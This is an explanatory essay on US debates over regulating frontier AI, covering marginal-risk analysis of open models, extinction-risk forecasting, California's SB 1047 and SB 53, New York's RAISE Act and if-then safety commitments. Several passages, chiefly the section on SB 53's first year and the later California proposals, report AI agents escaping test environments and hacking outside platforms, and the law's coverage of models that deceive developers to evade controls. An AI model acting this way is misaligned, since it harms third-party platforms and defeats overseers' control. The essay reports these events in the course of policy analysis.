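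Kapoor and colleagues adapted a six-step procedure from computer security and applied it to several examples, including fake sexual images of real people. The analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, in this case individuals and online groups who make images of people they know or of public figures. The analyst next describes the risk that already exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The analyst then lists existing defences, such as a nonprofit that coordinates the removal of known images across social media platforms.

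The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to this risk. Anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and people without technical skill can then use the result. Closed models have guardrails against this, but users can easily bypass such guardrails in an open model, and several incidents had occurred. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, although platforms can remove versions tailored for abuse. The last step is to state the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. One is that people will go on misusing the models already released, even if future models have strong safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" here.

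The researchers reached the opposite conclusion about automated tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new models too, and no one in the large research group knew of a case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. The researchers also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that those six studies could still be right but were not enough on their own to show an increase in risk.

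The paper found overall that there was not yet enough research to determine the size of the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. This supports Lofgren's phrase "little scientific evidence", but not Casado's further claim that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". The paper also sets aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and its procedure cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of, so it cannot help judge the chance of losing control of AI.

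A finding of low marginal risk can also go out of date quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, agree that language models now bring "real improvements to vulnerability detection". They say that AI might once again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

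The choice of baseline also matters, because each new release may add very little risk compared with last month's model even if the total increase over two years is large. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users can later weaken a model's protections by training it further. Casado wants "real, thorough research on marginal risk" before any new kind of law, but if nobody has to do that research, his rule could postpone the law indefinitely.

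### What early rules could cost

Waiting makes more sense if regulating early has serious drawbacks. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), by the founders of Casado's firm, calls bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over millions of customers, while a startup may be unable to afford them, so a safety law can protect the companies it was meant to restrain. In the podcast, Casado and his colleagues say that uncertainty about future rules already discourages companies from releasing open models and pushes American developers towards Chinese ones.

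SB 1047 is not the best example of this danger, because its cost threshold would have exempted nearly all startups. They could still have suffered if larger companies had stopped releasing the open models that startups build on.

Rules can also deprive people of useful products. Casado points to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and systems that diagnose illness better than doctors. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an unreleased product would have helped.

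A rule may also aim at the wrong target. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once feared encryption would help criminals hide their communications. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The government was right that criminals would use encryption, but it badly underestimated how much everyone else would need it.

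Casado has an interest in this argument. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", he told Brice (2024) in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, adding that academics and technologists should lead the discussion instead. But *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical account, reports that his firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. A firm that invests in AI companies gains from a high standard of evidence for regulation, which is a reason to check its claims carefully but does not make them false.

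### Whether estimates of extinction risk can justify regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Such estimates are often used as evidence against waiting. They agree that the risk should be a top priority for society if the chance really were 10 percent over a few decades.

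One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

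Another method is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur, even though nobody has seen one destroy civilisation. But no validated theory connects progress in AI to the chance of a catastrophe.

Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Even among the AI experts, a quarter said 12 percent or more and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

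Normally people can settle such disagreements by trusting whoever has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this does not work for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even when the true probability is one in a million.

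This floor changes only about 1 answer in 100, and the penalty for each is small. If the floor is ε, the two forecasters' scores differ by roughly ε² on average under a common scoring method. The effect of luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so if the forecasters answer different questions, showing reliably which one is better would take about 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but no forecaster will answer that many either.

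The tournament's short-term questions now allow a partial check of the forecasters' accuracy. Across 169 participants and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given probabilities of only 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests, while experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusted either group should prefer the superforecasters, whose estimates of extinction risk were lower. These results weaken that advice, although skill in predicting test scores may not extend to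 predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their view, a company barred from releasing an open model deserves an explanation that rests on more than a forecaster's hunch. They therefore think the burden of proof falls on those who want such restrictions, who must also show that their risk estimates are not inflated. They suspect the estimates are too high because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field or forecast its risks.

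The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accuses them of assuming that anyone who is uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were "certain that it's safe". It compares them to people who doubted in early March 2020 that COVID-19 would become a global disaster. The virus was spreading exponentially in Wuhan, but the doubters thought it speculative to assume that it would do the same elsewhere. The group thinks governments should have acted on their best guess.

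The comparison is only partly fair, because the world had seen many pandemics and epidemiologists had tested models of how diseases spread. The AI Futures Project makes a stronger point when it notes that governments routinely plan for risks that nobody can calculate. A quarter of forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent and a quarter put it above 40 percent, yet nobody suggests ignoring the danger until they agree. However, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed far more, with an upper-quartile estimate about 48 times the lower-quartile one, compared with 2.5 times for nuclear war.

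The most important reply is that declining to act also rests on an estimate of the risk. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule would pay for itself if that chance were above 1 percent. A legislator who accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is in effect judging the chance to be below 1 percent, with no better reference class than anyone else has. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk.

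Supporters of waiting could argue that their position rests on a principle about freedom, which does not require an estimate of the risk. This defence is reasonable when a rule is very restrictive, but it is weaker against a duty to test or report, because people accept many such duties without agreeing on the size of the risk. The principle also has to allow an exception for sufficiently serious dangers, and deciding when to use the exception requires some idea of how likely those dangers are.

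### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whatever the true risk turns out to be. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) sets out this view at length and recommends resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They contrast this with "nonproliferation", their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They consider nonproliferation hard to enforce, because the methods for building AI are widely known, and fragile, because it depends on a single barrier.

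They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- general protection for democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets
- preparation for later action, such as research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers
- defences that are useful in any future, including early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers
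- wider access to AI, for example through competition and open models, which would help defenders but could make a superintelligent system harder to control

They call the measures in the first three groups "no regret" policies. They recommend pursuing the last group cautiously and being ready to change course.

Their 2026 essay gives more practical examples. After the early internet worms, governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Someone who gets advice from a model on making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

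This policy does not really wait for observed harm, since hospitals have to repair their systems before an attack and transparency requirements are new rules for developers. Narayanan and Kapoor are much closer to the supporters of early regulation than Casado is, and the AI Futures Project calls them "maybe 75% allies". Their demand for strong evidence applies to restrictions. They say an intervention needs more justification if it anticipates harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this test, they think voluntary testing before release needs fairly little justification, and that it could give defenders useful time.

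Resilience has limits, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. It requires funding and cooperation from many agencies, and they describe the US government as poor at providing either. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The AI Futures Project objects that defensive AI offers no protection if its goals conflict with its users' goals. Resilience also works best against harms that a society can survive and repair, so it offers the least protection against the catastrophes that most worry supporters of early regulation.

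### What evidence would change their minds

By November 2026 the three researchers were putting more emphasis on how powerful AI could become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and announce a new research organisation called STABL. One of its main projects is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, to give early warning of the effects. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage by pursuing goals people did not intend, by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed.

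Their policy has changed less. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and say that resilience "must become central". They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, so their view now depends partly on future results, which could contradict it.

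In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a forecast by more than 1,300 people on Metaculus that gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They wrote that if they agreed, they would support making the safe transition to such AI a global priority. They did not agree, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they think reveals little about real work. A convincing forecast that AI would match people at real work would presumably change their position.

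Casado's essay does not specify how large a marginal risk would justify new laws, or what kind of study could establish that risk. He told Brice that making developers liable for harm was "maybe" worth doing with AI, but that it would break with 30 to 40 years of policy.

Some of the case for light regulation now depends on what can become law rather than on evidence. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that members of the incoming Congress want heavier regulation but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A stronger study of marginal risk would not necessarily change this political constraint.

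## The case for rules that produce evidence first

Casado wants research on marginal risk before any new kind of law, but AI companies hold much of the information this research needs. Some researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed starting with laws that make companies disclose it. Their position developed during an argument among academics over how much evidence is needed to justify a law.

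Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen academics, including Bommasani and Arora, published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

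They did not say how high the standard should be or what makes a policy highly committal. A ban on releasing certain models presumably would qualify, but a duty to report test results might not. They also wanted much more information. They thought transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, suggested a registry of capable models might be useful, and called for an early warning system combining laboratory tests with reports of real harm.

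### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the statement's proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of AI risks, were easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them. They mainly argued that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to delay one kind of regulation but hurry with another.

Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. If nobody knows whether an ingredient is harmful, a ban may be premature, but a label costs little and gives researchers information for studying the ingredient's effects.

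SB 1047's duties to test, keep records and report incidents were process regulation, and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. On this view, Lofgren's objection that there was "little scientific evidence" might have justified dropping the ban but not the rest. She seems to have partly agreed, since she welcomed the bill's public reporting requirements.

The distinction also bears on Newsom's complaint about thresholds. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, and say that a rule restricting the use of models would need careful cost-benefit analysis. But if a registration rule uses the wrong threshold, the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This answers the worry about covering too many models, but not Newsom's other worry, that a small but dangerous model would escape the rules.

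The distinction between rules that produce evidence and rules that restrict products is not always clear. A duty to hire independent assessors before release could delay a product for months if there are few assessors. A law can also make a company keep its own promise not to release dangerous models, which restricts what the company sells even though the legislature wrote no restriction.

### Fifteen objectives

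Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for producing evidence, which fall into four groups:

- a government institute that studies AI risks, tests systems and recommends good practice
- documents from developers, covering registration of frontier models, their intended uses and scale, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures
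- scrutiny of those documents, with redacted copies for the public, full copies for regulators, and power for courts to compare one developer's documents with another's
- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports

None of these would stop a company from releasing a model, but the three researchers expect the documents to change behaviour. Lawyers often warn engineers against describing a product's dangers in an email, because an opposing lawyer might later show it to a jury. If every developer had to write such dangers down, and the public and the courts could read the results, a careless company would compare badly with its competitors.

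Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions in early 2025 and judged that the European Union fully met nine of the objectives. They judged that the United States fully met one, by having a federal AI safety institute.

In response to the objection that these rules would burden developers, the paper argues that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding measures on the list. That is a good answer for those three companies, but a smaller developer that has promised nothing would face new costs, which the paper does not estimate.

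Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits later. Casper and colleagues agree that it could, but only if it persuaded people that action was necessary, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They think it would be odd to protect a democratic society from "its own access to information". This reply is convincing as long as the information is balanced. Incident reports record what went wrong but not the benefits, so a legislature that read only those would get a one-sided view.

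### The complaint about industry ties

Casper and colleagues also accused five of the seventeen signatories of leaving out their industry affiliations. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect. The statement listed only universities and a French research institute. In October 2024 the signatories added a note that several of them had other affiliations, without naming the people or the organizations.

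The complaint was justified, since a policymaker reading a call for caution about regulation would want to know about the ties. But it does not show that the ties shaped the argument. Twelve other people signed the statement, which favoured transparency rules that would apply to some of these companies.

All seventeen wrote about the subject again in the journal *Science* in July 2025, with three new co-authors. This time they disclosed Li's position at World Labs, Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale, and Liang's at Together AI and three other companies. They also disclosed ties that the critics had not mentioned, including Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia. The disclosures do not mention Varoquaux's company or Pineau, who had left Meta that spring.

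### Evidence beyond observed harm

The three new co-authors had worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's expert group published in June 2025. Li was one of its leaders and Rishi Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. They noted that medicine can rely on randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger than AI's. For AI, they interpreted evidence more broadly, as systematic analysis that considers both the science and the setting in which people use the technology.

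Their definition therefore includes more than observed harm. It covers adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and models and simulations of how a system might act in untested situations. It also covers comparisons with earlier technologies such as tobacco and fossil fuels, though the group says it is not suggesting that AI companies share those industries' motives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

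The nuclear example is weaker than it looks because physicists can base that prediction on a well-tested theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasts of extinction from AI have no such theory behind them. The report's test results are more useful. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and in April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google said its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.

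These results would not satisfy someone who insists on real-world examples, as the trade groups opposing SB 1047 did, but they are close to what Newsom had asked for in a "trajectory analysis". Almost all of the results came from the companies, so the expert group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers publish their safety claims and independent parties check them.

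The California group agreed with Casado that policymakers should concentrate on marginal risk and that the evidence on weapons and loss of control was inconclusive. But it saw the inconclusive evidence as a reason to consider rules that would produce better evidence, whereas Casado sees it as a reason to rely on existing law.

### What the *Science* authors recommended

The article in *Science* drops the demand for a high standard of evidence before highly committal policy. It says instead that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, which is close to what critics of that demand had argued. It even cites the critics' paper when it warns that people have misused the idea of evidence-based policy.

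They recommend encouraging developers to test models before release and to bring in outside evaluators. Developers and evaluators should then publish the test conditions, such as how long the evaluators had, whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to report bad results. Readers need these details because a favourable report is weak evidence if the evaluator had only two days and no right to publish an unfavourable one.

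Developers should also have to disclose more about their safety practices to the public, not only to governments, because journalists and academics often discover harms first. A 2024 index of 14 large AI companies found that most revealed little about how they reduce risks, and that the companies were least open about how people use their models after release. The paper also recommends that governments monitor harm after release, but notes that nobody has yet set precise standards for what counts as a harmful event, who must report it and who should receive the report.

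Independent researchers need legal protection, because measuring how easily someone could misuse a model often means bypassing its safeguards. Most developers' standard terms forbid this, so a researcher who does it risks losing access or facing legal action. A proposed "safe harbor" would protect people who follow agreed rules and report flaws responsibly, similar to protections that already exist in computer security.

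The *Science* paper also proposes strengthening defences outside AI, for example at companies that sell biological materials, and setting up formal ways for experts to work out where they agree. It would require disclosure but only "incentivize" testing before release. Its critics, Casper and colleagues, would go further and allow governments to require both internal and independent risk assessments.

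### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53. In July 2025 he expanded it into a transparency bill that drew on the California group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The final text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and handles incidents. The developer must follow the framework, review it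 every year, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

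Smaller developers whose models pass the computing threshold must publish basic facts about those models and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not require annual audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The state can still fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, including any promise not to release a model above some level of risk, so the law constrains companies less if they promise less.

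An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and in March 2026 she signed the final version, which has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

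According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the remaining differences are that New York sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further reporting rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
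| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Official summaries of incidents | from 1 January 2027 | from January 2028 |

SB 53 clearly meets four of the 15 objectives: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, documentation of security measures, and incident reporting. It partly meets four more. Developers must describe a model's intended uses but not its scale. They must say how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to involve any. They must publish their documents, but they may redact them and don't have to send the state the full versions.

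Whistleblower protection is the fourth. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But this covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reports that late amendments narrowed the group. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, but an engineer on another team who reports a danger that breaks no law may be unprotected.

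SB 53 does not meet the remaining seven objectives, which include model registration, disclosure of computing resources and regular monitoring reports after release. The RAISE Act meets the same four objectives as SB 53. Its oversight office might grow into something like the institute that Casper and colleagues proposed, but the act has no section on whistleblowers.

### What the first year revealed

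In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Supporters of SB 53 wanted California to learn about this kind of event, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The explanation is probably the definition of a "critical safety incident". Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law is intended to produce evidence before a disaster, but it makes most incident reports depend on observed harm.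 SB 1047's reporting duty would have applied whether or not anyone had been harmed.

Information about the hack came out in other ways. OpenAI published its own account. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The power to issue subpoenas is much older than SB 53, so this episode gives some support to those who would rely on existing law.

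OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Trust but Verify*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They still consider the law a critical first step, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar ones.

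Outsiders can't yet judge how well SB 53's confidential reporting works. The law exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests. The first official summary is not due until 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined figures. New York's law was not in force in 2026, so it produced no filings.

As of November 2026, federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, had not stopped California from carrying out SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes how Hochul signed the RAISE Act during the debate in Washington over preemption. The Trump administration has since promoted a self-regulatory safety framework. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as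 strict as its own.

### Whether disclosure leads to action

A developer that writes its own framework can choose what to measure and how to describe the results. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can comply with that rule and still run few tests for dangers it doesn't want to find. Having to follow its own framework may even encourage a company to make vague promises. California has begun to address this by passing SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations, described in a California State Assembly analysis as "effectively super-auditors", to assess AI models.

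Collecting evidence can also become a substitute for acting on it. Under SB 53, a state department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal agency should have the power to set and enforce safety standards. By contrast, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

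California soon considered going beyond transparency to largely substantive rules. In November 2026 a state agency recommended that the government set baseline safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing during training and after release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the proposals as a response to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. One of the four expert advisers was Alondra Nelson, who had signed the 2024 statement asking for a high evidentiary standard.

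Critics who warned of a slippery slope can say they were right, since the state moved from disclosure towards control in about a year. Casper and colleagues could reply that lawmakers should respond when evidence of danger grows. But the best-known evidence came from an incident that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report, so it is of little use in judging whether process regulation works. SB 53 also does not specify what the state must do if a developer's reports show that a model is dangerous. Supporters of if-then commitments want to decide that response in advance.

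## The case for acting on triggers agreed in advance

If-then commitments specify in advance which findings will trigger a safeguard. They are a compromise between waiting and acting early. Like Casado, their supporters would impose no costly safeguard until there is evidence of danger. But they count a dangerous capability as evidence, and testers can find one before anyone uses it to cause harm.

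Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He wanted companies to try such commitments voluntarily so that governments could later write the practical ones into regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks with similar commitments.

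### A model that could replace an expert adviser

Karnofsky's main example is about chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, and very few of those want to. But an expert might be able to guide a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. If an AI model could do the same, anyone with access to it would have an expert adviser.

The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire capability", is the ability to give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The novice would have a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

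An ideal test would give some novices the model and basic equipment, give others only the equipment, textbooks and a search engine, and see how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this test, because it would mean making and releasing real weapons. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe that is about as hard to work with, but such experiments are slow and expensive, so most developers relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These tests can identify models that are unlikely to be good advisers, but a model that does well may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

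Once a model has the capability, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

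The safeguards are therefore due when the capability arrives, rather than on a set date. Because good safeguards take time to build and tests are imprecise, Karnofsky recommends that the developer act when tests suggest a model is getting close to the tripwire. The developer would probably have to pause development if the safeguards were not ready.

People who disagree about when the danger will come can accept the same trigger. Suppose a rule requires a company to adopt safeguards costing $100 million, but only if a model reaches the trigger. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of that happening within two years expects the rule to bring in safeguards soon. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 percent expects the safeguards to cost only $2 million on average, plus the cost of testing.

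They still have to agree that the capability would be dangerous enough to justify the safeguards. The sceptic also has to trust the tests, because if the tests are inconclusive, the company may pay the full $100 million to prevent a danger that does not exist.

Karnofsky thinks acting on triggers agreed in advance works best for sudden catastrophes that developers can prevent, and less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents. It would therefore do little about the discrimination and misinformation that Lofgren wanted California to put first. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested six capabilities that might deserve advance commitments.

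### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed them. It had decided that its previous model did not, but it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 did. Anthropic called the decision proactive, although its policy required the safeguards for any model it had not found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

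Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI programs that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under that limit, which would give the security team a chance to notice.

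The words "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a company tests its model and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it could help a novice obtain a weapon. If safeguards are required only when someone has shown that the model is dangerous, the company can release it without them. If they are required unless the company can rule out the danger, it must add them, even though the evidence is the same.

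The wording of a trigger also affects how thoroughly a company tests for danger. If safeguards apply only once somebody has shown danger, a company can avoid them by running weak tests. A company that must rule out danger, as drug manufacturers must, has a reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones would leave the safeguards in place.

The disadvantage is more false alarms. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and later led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published more than nine months after the Opus 4 decision, he wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. A sceptic who had agreed to the trigger expecting that it would probably never apply could reasonably feel misled.

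If this was a false alarm, acting on it did fairly little harm. Anthropic's tests suggested that the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing power, though they sometimes block legitimate questions. "Cannot rule out" is much harder to accept as a reason to pause development.

### How triggers go wrong

Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

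Tests can also miss what a model can do. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

Companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, and a severe penalty for crossing it gives them a reason to conclude that they haven't. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he says the pressure was distorting its assessment of risk.

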